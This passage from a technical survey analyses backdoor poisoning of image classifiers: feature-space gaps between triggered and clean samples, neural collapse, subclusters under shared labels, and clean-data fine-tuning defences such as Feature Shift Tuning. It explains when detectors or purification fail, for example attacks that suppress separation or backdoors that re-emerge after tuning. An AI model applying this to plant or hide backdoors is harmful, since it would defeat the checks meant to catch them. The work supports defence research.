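The means of the other nine classes lie 5.1 to 6.2 from the clean aeroplane mean without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 from it with the trigger. Every triggered group is also tighter than its clean counterpart. Granziol concludes that the network maps triggered images from any class into a compact region near the target class. The measurements support that conclusion, but they are not evidence that the region coincides with the clean aeroplanes.

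For cars, the trigger reduces the distance between their mean and the clean aeroplanes' mean by 73%, from 5.9 to 1.6. This is less than the clean aeroplanes' own spread of 2.2, which seems to suggest that the groups overlap. The mean squared distance between images from two groups is the sum of the two squared spreads and the squared distance between the means. By this formula, a triggered car is typically about as far from a clean aeroplane as two clean aeroplanes are from each other (3.1), while two triggered cars are only 2.0 apart and so form a compact group.

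A detector could still separate them, depending on the direction of the spread. If the aeroplanes' variance were divided evenly among 512 features, the number in a ResNet-18, their standard deviation along the line between the two means would be about 0.1, and the means would be 16 standard deviations apart. If all the variance lay along that line, the means would be less than one standard deviation apart. The Spectral Signatures condition also depends on the largest spread in any single direction, which can't be calculated from the total variance.

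### The gap for the poisoned group as a whole

The poisoned training samples come from all nine classes, so the gap is the distance from the clean aeroplane mean to the average of the nine triggered means. If the triggered groups represent the poisoned samples well, that distance is at most 1.4, the average of the nine separate distances. It is smaller unless all nine means lie in the same direction from the aeroplane mean, because offsets in different directions partly cancel.

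A gap of 1.4 would account for only about 3% of the target class's variance, partly because the poison share is so small. It would still be far larger than the gap expected by chance, since the means of two random groups of clean aeroplanes of the same sizes would be about 0.1 apart.

The clean classes in this network had not collapsed. If their means form roughly the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, each lies about 3.8 from the overall mean, and the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about a third, compared with nearly zero in a collapsed network. The trigger evidently moves images most of the way to the target class even when collapse is incomplete, as one would expect if the network had learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence for aeroplanes.

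### Aeroplanes with a trigger

The best evidence that a trigger component remains comes from the aeroplanes, which are already in the target class. Adding the trigger moves their mean by 1.9, leaving it further from the clean aeroplane mean than the mean of any other triggered group. If the trigger only replaced other content with aeroplane features, it would probably move them very little.

Part of this shift could come from stronger ordinary aeroplane features. The clean aeroplane mean has length 5.2, the triggered mean has length 6.7, and the distance between them is 1.9. The mean therefore moved about 1.4 outwards along its original direction and 1.3 perpendicular to it. Scaling up the existing features can explain only the outward movement.

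The other nine groups have perpendicular displacements of about 1.0 to 1.7. Leftover content from the original class is another possible cause of these displacements, since the network may still represent a triggered car as slightly car-like. This cannot explain the displacement of the aeroplanes. The measurements do not show whether the perpendicular displacements share a direction, as they would if the trigger added the same component to every image.

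Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, provide indirect support for a separate trigger component. Their method finds the target class of a trained network by suppressing the features that each class normally relies on. In the linear version of their argument, an ordinary class's weight vector is a combination of its clean training examples, so an input orthogonal to all of them cannot raise the class's score. The target class's weight vector also includes a triggered example, and the part of that example outside the span of the clean ones still raises the score, which identifies the target class. The method improved several existing detectors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet. If trigger features had merged completely with class features, suppressing the class features should have removed both. But Yang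 and colleagues' linear argument assumes that the triggered example lies partly outside that span, and their detectors do not measure the distance between groups of images.

Triggered images also approach the target class late in the network. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) measures the angle between test images' feature vectors and the target-class mean at successive layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks were BadNets and ISSBA, which uses a different trigger for each image. In the second half of the network, clean images from the target class began to approach the mean before triggered images did. The same happened with MobileNetV2 on GTSRB. Triggered images may therefore look more like the target class when distances are measured in the last hidden layer than in the layers before it.

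### Which images the distances describe

The caption to Granziol's feature table gives the poisoning rate but not the number of training epochs or whether the images came from the training or the test set. The triggered aeroplanes, at least, were created for the measurement and are not poisoned samples, because the training code never adds the trigger to images of the target class.

How to interpret the large clean spreads depends on which set the images came from. If they were test images, the training features might have collapsed much further, as in the networks of Hui and colleagues. If they were training images, the network was still far from complete collapse when Granziol measured it, and longer training might have brought the groups closer.

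The code also includes two kinds of poisoning. In the fixed version, the same images carry the trigger in every epoch. In the random version, the code decides whether to poison an image each time it loads it, so a car can have its correct label in one epoch and appear with the trigger and the label "aeroplane" in the next. At 1% random poisoning, about 60% of the images outside the target class would have appeared with the trigger at least once after 90 epochs, and about 99% after 450 epochs. The network would have trained on tens of thousands of different triggered images instead of 450 fixed ones. That should make it easier for the network to place new triggered images near the earlier ones, so its distances might understate the gap in an ordinary attack, where the poisoned images are fixed.

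### Ninety epochs and 450

Granziol compared two training lengths, but only for attack success. These networks used 2% poisoning and data augmentation, and training added a penalty of strength $\kappa$ on the squared slope of the loss with respect to the input. The penalty is a defence that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in an image, including the trigger.

| Penalty strength $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
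|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 84.2% | 82.1% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 82.3% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 79.1% | 6.6% | 70.7% |

Under the strongest penalty, the backdoor had almost no effect after 90 epochs but succeeded 70.7% of the time after 450, while clean accuracy rose by only 3.9 percentage points. The penalty appears to have delayed the backdoor more than prevented it. A defender who tested the network after 90 epochs would have greatly underestimated the risk.

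Granziol also proves that the penalty, on its own, makes the network's sensitivity along the trigger decay exponentially during training. The ordinary loss on the poisoned samples increases that sensitivity, because the network can fit them only by responding to the trigger. Over the longer training run, the loss evidently had the larger effect, which is why these results seem to conflict with the proof.

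After 90 epochs under the strongest penalty, the network assigned more than nine in ten triggered test images to classes other than the target. After 450 epochs, it assigned most of them to the target class. An image counts as a success whether it lands just past the decision boundary or reaches the target-class mean, so the comparison does not show how the gap between triggered images and that mean changed.

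## Two kinds of image under one label in Coarse CIFAR-10

Granziol's argument assumes that samples with the same label end up at the same point. This is a theorem in a simplified model of training that ignores the content of the images, but content does matter in real networks. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) gave two kinds of photograph the same label, and their features remained separate even after the features for that label appeared to have collapsed. None of the images carried a trigger, but the experiment tests whether a shared label is enough to merge two groups.

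### Why theory predicts a complete merger

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) introduced the unconstrained features model, which treats the feature vector of every training image as a free variable that training can move anywhere, whatever the image shows. The justification is that a very large network could produce almost any features for its training images, so the theory leaves out the layers that compute them. Theorists still use the model, for example in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026).

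Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, a penalty on large values. For $N$ training images with features $h_i$ and labels $y_i$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(W h_i + b,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_i \|h_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2 .$$

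Zhu and colleagues proved that if the classes are the same size and the features have at least as many dimensions as there are classes, every global minimum is a complete neural collapse. With more dimensions than classes, there are no other local minima where training could get stuck. They also trained real networks on randomly generated labels, and these collapsed too, which suggests that the labels alone can determine the outcome.

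Poisoned samples merge with clean ones in this model because the objective depends on an image only through its label. With $W$ and $b$ fixed, the best feature vector for an image minimises $\ell(Wh+b,y)/N + \lambda_H\|h\|^2/2$. This function is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which is the same for every image with label $y$. A triggered frog and a clean aeroplane with the same label therefore get identical features, and the gap is zero. This step holds for unequal class sizes, including a target class enlarged by poisoned samples, but it requires $\lambda_H > 0$. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* notes that models of this kind typically collapse exactly with any nonzero amount of regularisation.

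Convexity also has a less convenient consequence. If two images share a label and their features $h$ and $h'$ follow the gradient continuously, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|h-h'\| \le -\lambda_H\,\|h-h'\| .$$

In the model, the distance between the poisoned and clean features can only shrink from the first step, so features that start out mixed can never separate. Yet Liu and colleagues saw a BadNets cluster form early in training. The model therefore leaves out whatever creates the cluster, which is a reason for caution about its prediction that the cluster will disappear.

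Even within the model, a merger may be hard to notice. The loss moves features only along combinations of the classifier's weight vectors. In all other directions, weight decay shrinks every image's features by the same factor. If two groups already exist when the directions of the weight vectors settle, the gap between them and the spread within each shrink at the same rate in those other directions, so the groups remain as easy to tell apart. Mixon and colleagues used no weight decay. In their approximation of early training, the features shared by a class grow exponentially while the differences within the class don't change, so the class looks more collapsed only because its mean has grown.

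### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs and called the result Coarse CIFAR-10. Aeroplanes shared a label with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. The pairing followed the order of the class numbers, not resemblance. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels for about 350 epochs and used the original ten labels only to analyse the features afterwards.

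They repeated the training with every combination of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three weight decays ($5\times10^{-3}$, $5\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$). Six of the nine networks reached zero training error, and two more came within 0.5% of it. The ninth, with the highest learning rate and the strongest weight decay, did not fit the data well. The main results use a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$. With these settings, NC1 and NC2, calculated for the five labels, fell as neural collapse predicts.

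Yang and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between the features of every pair of original classes at several points in training. Images of the same original class drew together early. At that stage, two classes that shared a label, such as dogs and aeroplanes, were roughly as far from each other as from other classes. They drew together later, but at the end of training images were still closer to their own original class than to its partner. This difference remained after 1,000 epochs, and in a t-SNE plot of the aeroplane-and-dog label the two classes still formed separate clusters.

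Yang and colleagues then tested whether they could recover the ten original classes from the features alone. They reduced the training features to two dimensions with t-SNE and used k-means to split each label into two clusters, which gave ten reconstructed classes. They trained a linear classifier on the full-dimensional features to predict these classes and applied it to the CIFAR-10 test set. Because the clusters have no names, the researchers tried the possible ways of matching clusters to classes and reported the best accuracy, which was over 93%. This is close to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start.

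### Small in absolute terms, large in relative terms

The 93% measures the relative gap. Like t-SNE, a linear classifier is insensitive to the overall scale of the features, since it can multiply a small difference by a large weight. The classifier also shows that the separation exists in the full feature space and extends to new images, which a t-SNE plot does not show. But Hui and colleagues found that test features collapse less than training features, so the test images may have been easier to separate than the training images.

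A low NC1 limits the absolute gap more tightly here than in a poisoned network, because all five labels contain two groups. If the two halves of every label are separated by the same distance $\|d_\parallel\|$ in the directions that distinguish the labels, and each class mean lies at distance $R$ from the overall mean, the gaps add $0.2\,\|d_\parallel\|^2/R^2$ to NC1. An NC1 of 0.01 would therefore allow a gap of at most about $0.22R$ in these directions, and an NC1 of 0.001 about $0.07R$. NC1 does not restrict the gap in the other 508 of the 512 dimensions. Label clusters can therefore contain subclusters, since a small absolute gap can still be large relative to the spread within each class.

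### Where the subclusters are weak or missing

Yang and colleagues also saw the fine structure when they used DenseNet-121 and when they paired the CIFAR-10 classes at random. VGG, which lacks the shortcut connections of ResNet and DenseNet, did not separate the two classes under a label even early in training, and the distances within and between them shrank together. They had no explanation for this. But Hui and colleagues had listed VGG networks on CIFAR-10 among the exceptions to training collapse, so the details of training may matter as much as the architecture. In ResNet-18, the strength of the subclusters also depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

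How well the merged classes separate also depends on how similar they are. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official groups of five related classes, and Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 using these groups as labels. Within one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Within a group of invertebrates, crabs and lobsters mixed. The original classes separated much better when Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes at random instead.

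A small network trained on artificial data showed the same dependence. Yang and colleagues generated eight Gaussian clusters and gave each pair of clusters one label. They then divided the mean squared distance between the features of the two clusters by the mean squared distance within a cluster. If both clusters have total variance $V$ in the features, this ratio is $1 + \|d\|^2/2V$, so it measures the relative gap. The ratio increased with the distance between the two clusters in the input, the dimension of the data and the width of the network. Weight decay made no difference in this experiment, although it makes collapse exact in the unconstrained features model.

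Other evidence on groups within classes is mixed. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes an image model trained to match photographs of organisms with text descriptions of their species. After extensive training, differences in appearance within a species remained in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. NC1 would not measure variation in these directions. However, the training targets are text embeddings that reflect the biological hierarchy, and the paper concludes that the model does not undergo neural collapse. In contrast, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* cites a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues for the finding that collapse makes groups within a class less separable.

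### A theorem for four clusters

Yang and colleagues prove that subclusters form in a simple case. The data come from four Gaussian clusters of equal size, whose means have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. Two clusters are labeled $+1$ and two are labeled $-1$. A network with one hidden layer starts from small random weights and learns its first layer by gradient descent, with the second layer fixed. After a certain number of steps, with high probability, the hidden features of two samples from the same cluster are much closer together than those of two samples from different clusters with the same label.

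This happens because different neurons respond to the two clusters. A neuron's overlap with each cluster mean starts at a random value. For clusters with the label $+1$, only positive overlaps grow. Roughly a quarter of the neurons start with a positive overlap with the first cluster and a negative one with the second, so they learn to respond to the first cluster only. The proof must also show that neurons align more with the cluster means than with the noise in individual samples.

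That requires strict conditions. The dimension $d$ of the data must be much larger than the cube of the number of samples, and the noise must be small compared with the cluster means, but not too small. Yang and colleagues measure the noise relative to the means with $\mathfrak{c} = 8\kappa\sqrt{d}/\tau$, where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension and $\tau$ is the length of the means. The conditions force $\mathfrak{c}$ to be well below 1. In their example, $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = d^{0.52}$, so $\mathfrak{c} = 8d^{-0.02}$, which falls below 1 only when $d$ exceeds $10^{45}$, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Because the theorem describes a mathematical limit, the experiments are much better evidence for real networks.

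The theorem also applies only early in training, while the inputs to the neurons are small enough for the activation function to be cubic. The number of steps is proportional to $1/(\omega\tau^3)$, where $\omega$ is the scale of the initial weights. Li and Liu's learning time for a trigger has the same form because it describes the same kind of growth. The theorem helps explain why subclusters appear, but it does not show that they survive the terminal phase.

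Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, follow training to its limit under a different assumption, that any two inputs are positively correlated if they share a label and negatively correlated otherwise. Under some further assumptions about the data and the initial weights, a two-layer network started from small weights then maps each class onto a single direction. The classes separate early, and the features within each class align later. Even then, the features of a class may differ in length, so two groups with the same label could still have different means.

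The perpendicular clusters of Yang and colleagues fall outside this assumption, because samples from different clusters with the same label are not reliably correlated. Whether a shallow network collapses therefore depends on the data, which the unconstrained features model leaves out. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) shows that for a two-layer network, the question is whether any first-layer weights can send all the inputs of a class to the same vector while keeping the classes perpendicular. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) comes closer to the original prediction. In the networks it studies, a small loss and a small gradient together guarantee that the features have roughly collapsed, and training can reach this state on some well-separated data. The guarantee still allows a small gap with an even smaller spread.

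### From subclasses to poisoned samples

Coarse CIFAR-10 contains no poisoned samples, so applying its results to backdoored networks is an inference. In ResNets and DenseNets, two groups of images with different content can share a label and remain distinguishable after the label's features have apparently collapsed. Poisoned samples and clean target images also share a label, and they differ systematically because only the poisoned samples carry the trigger. The two groups may therefore still be distinguishable after neural collapse in the target class. How likely this is depends on how closely the case of the poisoned samples resembles that of the dogs that shared a label with the aeroplanes.

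For attacks that change labels, the resemblance is strong. A triggered frog labelled as an aeroplane differs from a clean aeroplane both in having a trigger and in showing a frog. Detecting the trigger also helps the network reduce its training loss, because only the trigger distinguishes these frogs from the ones labelled as frogs. In Coarse CIFAR-10, the network distinguished dogs from aeroplanes even though this did not reduce the training loss.

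A trigger is also simpler than the content of a photograph, which should help the group form early. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) used handwritten digits in which most images of each digit shared a colour. For the first two epochs, the colour almost completely determined the network's output, and groups of images with different colours became separable. The persistent BadNets and Blend clusters that Liu and colleagues observed are consistent with this reasoning.

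However, the network needs the trigger only until it has determined the label. Later layers could discard information about both the trigger and the frog. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images also show the same kind of object as the clean ones, so the two groups may be more like bicycles and motorcycles than dogs and aeroplanes. This would make the groups more likely to merge, as Liu and colleagues saw for the label-consistent attack. Qi and colleagues' different result would then mean that the trigger alone can keep the groups apart.

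Poisoned samples usually come from many classes. They may split into subclusters, as under BadNets, or form one tight cluster, as under Blend. Coarse CIFAR-10 had only one additional class under each label, so results on it don't show which is more likely.

The poisoned group may also be much smaller than the clean one, whereas the merged classes were equally large. A small group has less influence on what the network learns early, so a rare or faint trigger might not produce a cluster. If a small cluster does form, it should merge no faster than a large one, because in the unconstrained features model the force that pulls an image towards others with the same label does not depend on how many images its group contains. The small cluster would be harder to detect, however.

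Poisoned images depart further from the theorem in their position in input space. Flynn and colleagues model two classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A triggered image from the second class is centred at $\alpha v - \mu$, where $v$ is the trigger and $\alpha$ its strength, and it carries the label of the first. If $\alpha v$ is perpendicular to $\mu$ and has the same length, the poisoned mean has a cosine of 0.71 with the clean mean of its original class and −0.71 with the clean mean of the target class. These groups become nearly perpendicular only when the trigger is very strong, with cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 when $\alpha v$ is ten times as long as $\mu$. The data also violate Min and colleagues' assumption, since the poisoned images are positively correlated with images that have the other label. Neither the theorem on subclusters nor the theorem on collapse applies to a typical label-changing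 attack.

### Images whose content contradicts their label

Triggered frogs are similar in some ways to images that go against a shortcut. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained networks for 500 epochs on a version of CIFAR-10 in which a misleading attribute, the shortcut, matched the label in 95% of images. The networks learned the attribute for about the first 60 epochs, and NC1 fell quickly. NC1 then levelled off, whereas on ordinary CIFAR-10 it went to zero. The loss on the other 5% of images also eventually reached zero, but Wang and colleagues conclude that the features of these images kept the classes from collapsing completely.

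In a frog image with the trigger added, the misleading attribute is the frog itself, which has a different label in nearly every other image. A small group of such images could delay the collapse of the target class in the same way. But poisoned images share a feature that identifies them, the trigger, while the exceptions in Wang and colleagues' data had no such simple feature in common.

Random label errors are the extreme case of images with no such feature. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, after replacing between 2.5% and 40% of the labels with random ones. They measured memorisation by how far the features of the corrupted training images lay from the mean of test images of their true class. They measured dilation by NC1 on test images, where a larger value means weaker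 collapse. With cross-entropy loss, the square root of NC1 rose roughly in proportion to memorisation, as long as memorisation wasn't too high.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the limited flexibility of real networks, which tend to map similar images to similar features. A mislabelled frog looks like any other frog, so the network can separate it only by learning details of that particular image. Doing so disturbs the features of other frogs and spreads them out. In their model for two classes with means $h_1$ and $h_2$, let $u_1$ be the features of images that belong to the second class but carry the label of the first. The distance these images can travel from their true class is limited by

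$$\eta\,\|h_2-u_1\| \le \frac{C_{MD}\,r}{\|h_1-h_2\|},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level, $r$ the spread of the correctly labelled images and $C_{MD}$ a constant. For the mislabelled images to merge completely with the class whose label they carry, the spread has to rise to $\eta\|h_1-h_2\|^2/C_{MD}$. Training has to balance that cost against the loss on the mislabelled images, so they may stop short and leave a gap.

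The dilation was measured on test images, so it does not show that label errors prevent collapse on the training set. Zhu and colleagues' networks collapsed even with random labels. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that their model leaves out the memorisation of correctly labelled images, which could partly undo the extra spread in the training features.

In a related test, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class of CIFAR-10 into two, which gave 20 labels. The features first gathered into ten clusters, one for each original class. Later, the network partly separated the two halves of each class, although their images looked alike. At the end of training, the two halves were still closer to each other than to other classes.

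Poisoned samples should be easier to move than mislabelled ones because they share a pattern that the network can learn. A rule such as "a white square means aeroplane" works for every triggered frog and doesn't affect the clean frogs, so the network doesn't have to memorise each image. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, this would correspond to a much larger $C_{MD}$, with little extra spread even if the poisoned samples move all the way to the target class. A shared trigger therefore removes one obstacle to merging. Unlike random label errors, the poisoned samples also have a common feature that can hold them together as a group.

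The timing also differs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) trained a network on 100 artificial samples, with a 10% chance of flipping each label. The network first learned the signal common to each class and only later memorised the samples with wrong labels. By contrast, under most of the attacks Li and colleagues studied, the loss on poisoned images had almost disappeared after two epochs, before the network had fitted many of the clean ones.

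The distinction is less clear when the network has trouble detecting the trigger. If only a handful of images carry a faint warp, the network may have to memorise them one by one, as it does with random label errors. Some of the WaNet images that TellTale missed may be examples, since the network had not learned to give them the target label.

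## What fine-tuning on clean data does to the separation

In every experiment so far, the poisoned samples stayed in the training data until the end of training. But a defender often has only the finished network and a small set of clean images. The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the network, training it a little longer on those images in the hope that the backdoor fades. Whether this works depends partly on where the triggered images lie relative to the target class, and successful fine-tuning changes their position.

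### Separate at 10% poisoning, tangled at 1%

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks that they had trained for 100 epochs on poisoned CIFAR-10. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and the tuning set was 1,000 clean images held back from training. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, the label-consistent attack and SSBA (called ISSBA above), which hides a different trigger in each image.

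At high poisoning rates, retraining only the final classifier on clean images, without changing the features, brought attack success below 5% for all four attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At low rates, both this method and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network failed. The same pattern appeared with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on GTSRB.

The threshold for success fell between poisoning rates of 5% and 10% for the label-changing attacks and between 1% and 5% for the label-consistent one. These results agree when measured by the poison's share of the target class, since both methods worked when that share was about half or more and failed when it was a third or less.

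Min and colleagues looked for the reason in t-SNE plots of the Blend networks, using half of the CIFAR-10 test set. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed a group clearly separate from the clean target images. At 1%, the two groups overlapped. The networks had presumably not seen these triggered images in training, so the plots do not directly show the poisoned training samples. Min and colleagues do not propose a mechanism for the effect of the poisoning rate. Perhaps a network trained on few poisoned samples reuses the features of the target class instead of developing separate ones for the trigger.

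### Why retraining the classifier can fail

Retraining the classifier leaves every feature vector where it was and only redraws the boundaries between classes. Let $h^*$ be the features of a triggered image and $m_{\text{clean}}$ the mean of the clean target images. Write $\rho_c$ for the distance from $m_{\text{clean}}$ to the new boundary between the target class $t$ and another class $c$. The lead of the target class over $c$ at the triggered image is then at least

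$$\|w_t - w_c\|\,\big(\rho_c - \|h^* - m_{\text{clean}}\|\big).$$

A triggered image still gets the target label under a new classifier if it is closer to the clean target mean than any of the classifier's boundaries are. Those boundaries can't be very close to the mean, because the classifier must still recognise the clean target images spread around it. In Granziol's network at 1% poisoning, where the target class was aeroplanes, the triggered means were less than half as far from the clean aeroplane mean as any other class mean was, so a boundary halfway between the classes would leave them on the aeroplane side.

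This also explains how a detector can succeed where retraining the classifier fails. Detection requires a gap between the groups that is large relative to the spread within each group, while retraining requires a gap that is large relative to the distance to the boundary. If the gap is 2, the spread along that direction is 0.2 and the nearest boundary is 5 away, the poisoned group is easy to detect, but no reasonable new boundary will separate it from the other group. SPECTRE's success against Blend in Qi and colleagues' networks, at only 0.3% poisoning, is therefore compatible with the tangled plot at 1%.

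A large gap between triggered and clean features makes it possible for fine-tuning to remove the backdoor, but doesn't guarantee it. By the linear argument of Yang, Miller and Kesidis, which also applies here, retraining on clean images can't change the effect of a trigger feature that no clean image shares, except through weight decay. At high poisoning rates, the triggered and clean features evidently overlapped enough for fine-tuning to work.

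### Resetting and freezing the classifier

If triggered images are too close to the target class for a new boundary to exclude them, the features have to change. Min and colleagues first tried keeping the old classifier fixed and tuning only the layers below it, but the features did not change enough. They then replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. In one version they tuned the whole network, and in the other they froze the random classifier and tuned only the layers below it.

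The table shows the results for Blend at 1% poisoning, next to the average attack success over all four attacks at 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Clean accuracy, Blend 1% | Attack success, Blend 1% | Average attack success, eight cases | Triggered images in the t-SNE plot, Blend 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 95.1% | 98.1% | 89.9% | Tangled with the target class |
| Classifier only | 94.5% | 99.0% | 90.9% | Same features as before |
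| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.0% | 82.4% | 74.4% | Still tangled |
| Reset classifier, tune everything | 93.9% | 61.2% | 52.6% | Still tangled |
| Reset and frozen classifier, tune features | 92.0% | 8.5% | 15.1% | Clearly separate |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 images outside the target class. With the Blend trigger, the untreated network assigned about 8,830 of them to the target class. Retraining the classifier raised that number by nearly 80, so the new boundaries were slightly worse. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to about 7,410, and resetting the classifier reduced it to about 5,510. Resetting and freezing the classifier reduced it to 765.

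"Tangled" is a loose description of the fourth row. By then, almost 3,500 triggered images were no longer in the target region, although Min and colleagues describe the plot as similar to the original. The plots match the attack success rates at the extremes but are less informative about the cases in between.

Freezing the random classifier probably matters because it forces the features to change. The old features already separate the clean classes well, so a classifier that is free to train can quickly adapt to them, and the features then change little. With the classifier frozen, the features of each clean class have to move to fit its random weights. The tuning data contains no triggered images, so nothing keeps their features with those of the aeroplanes as the clean features move.

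On Tiny-ImageNet, with a Swin transformer, the method almost eliminated the backdoors but reduced average accuracy from 85.2% to 71.5%. For the label-consistent attack at 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, attack success was still 65.0% after tuning. On GTSRB, attack success averaged 43.9% over 16 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, and in three attacks at 1% poisoning it rose again as tuning continued. The tuning images were all clean, so the network must have recovered the backdoor from what remained in its weights.

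### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues wanted the features to move without giving up a classifier that could adapt. Their method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), starts from a random classifier and tunes the whole network, with a penalty for returning to the original weights $w^{\text{ori}}$. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the features and $\theta$ for the parameters of the layers that compute them. The objective is

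$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(w^\top h_\theta(x),\,y\big)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\| = \|w^{\text{ori}}\| .$$

Without the constraint, the weights could make the penalty as negative as they liked by growing in the direction opposite to $w^{\text{ori}}$. After each step, the algorithm therefore rescales them to their original length. With both lengths equal,

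$$\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle = \|w^{\text{ori}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\|w - w^{\text{ori}}\|^2 ,$$

so the penalty rewards distance from the old classifier. The defender has no triggered images and can't push their features away directly, and Min and colleagues use the old weights as a stand-in for the old features. Neural collapse gives some support for this choice, because in a collapsed network the weight vectors line up with the class means.

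The penalty can't remove a backdoor by itself. If tuning rotated all the features and the classifier together, the new weights could be far from the old ones, yet every image, with or without the trigger, would keep its label. FST works only if the triggered features don't move with the clean ones. This is likely because the tuning data contain no triggered images, but it isn't guaranteed.

In the 2023 experiments, FST reduced attack success for Blend at 1% poisoning to 0.2%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, including WaNet and SIG, attack success averaged 0.5%, compared with 87.8% before tuning and 11.8% with the reset and frozen classifier. Average accuracy fell by one percentage point. On GTSRB, where the frozen classifier had done badly, attack success averaged 0.4% with FST. FST needed 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, whereas the two simpler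 methods with a reset classifier ran for 100. It still worked with a tuning set of 50 images.

Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of Adaptive-Blend, one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress separation, from 83.0% to 1.4%. In the t-SNE plots, the triggered images were tightly mixed with the target class before fine-tuning and clearly separate afterwards.

FST is less convenient to apply when the old classifier has several layers. On VGG19, it failed when Min and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer alone. When they extended the penalty to all the linear layers at the end of the network, the average attack success rate was 6.2%.

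### Separation without a working backdoor

In the networks of earlier sections, a separate group of poisoned samples indicated a backdoor. After successful fine-tuning, a gap instead indicates that the backdoor has been removed. The triggered images are far from the clean aeroplanes because the network no longer classifies them as aeroplanes.

The size of the gap between triggered samples and clean samples of the target class doesn't determine whether the backdoor works. Suppose that clean aeroplanes lie at +6 on the axis that separates aeroplanes from frogs, clean frogs lie at −6, and the boundary is at 0. The network classifies triggered frogs at +5 as aeroplanes, and the gap is 1. If fine-tuning moves them to −5, the gap grows to 11 and the backdoor stops working. In another network, the triggered frogs might lie at +5 on this axis but 11 units away from the clean aeroplanes in a perpendicular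 direction. The gap would again be about 11, but the backdoor would work.

The backdoor works on a triggered image only if the network scores the target class above every other class, and the attack success rate measures how often this happens. Measurements of the separation should therefore be reported with the attack success rate. Detecting a poisoned cluster also doesn't show that the backdoor still works. If a defender ran Activation Clustering on a successfully tuned network, grouping the original training images by their labels, it might still find two groups among the images labelled "aeroplane". The smaller group would contain frogs that the network now classifies correctly, so it would help identify the poison even though the backdoor had stopped working.

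After fine-tuning, a triggered frog image might rejoin the clean frogs or end up with the cats. Either would count as a failed attack, so the attack success rate can't distinguish between them. Min and colleagues report accuracy on clean images and attack success, but not how often a triggered frog gets the label "frog". To check whether triggered images fully return to their own classes, one could measure the distance from each class's triggered images to that class's clean mean, before and after tuning.

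### Replacing the classifier with a symmetric frame

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) developed a similar procedure, ETF-FT, through different reasoning. They had concluded from their collapse measurements, discussed earlier, that a backdoor distorts the symmetry of the last layer. ETF-FT overwrites that layer's weights with a randomly oriented simplex equiangular tight frame, freezes them, and tunes the rest of the network on clean images.

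The symmetric frame that ETF-FT uses as its classifier is almost the same as the reset and frozen classifier of Min and colleagues. Adding the same vector to every weight vector does not change the network's probabilities, so only the differences between the weight vectors matter. If ten weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting their average from each turns them into the symmetric frame. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. On CIFAR-10, a random classifier is therefore close to a symmetric frame, except perhaps in its overall scale. With more classes, the small deviations add up, and the exact frame could make more difference.

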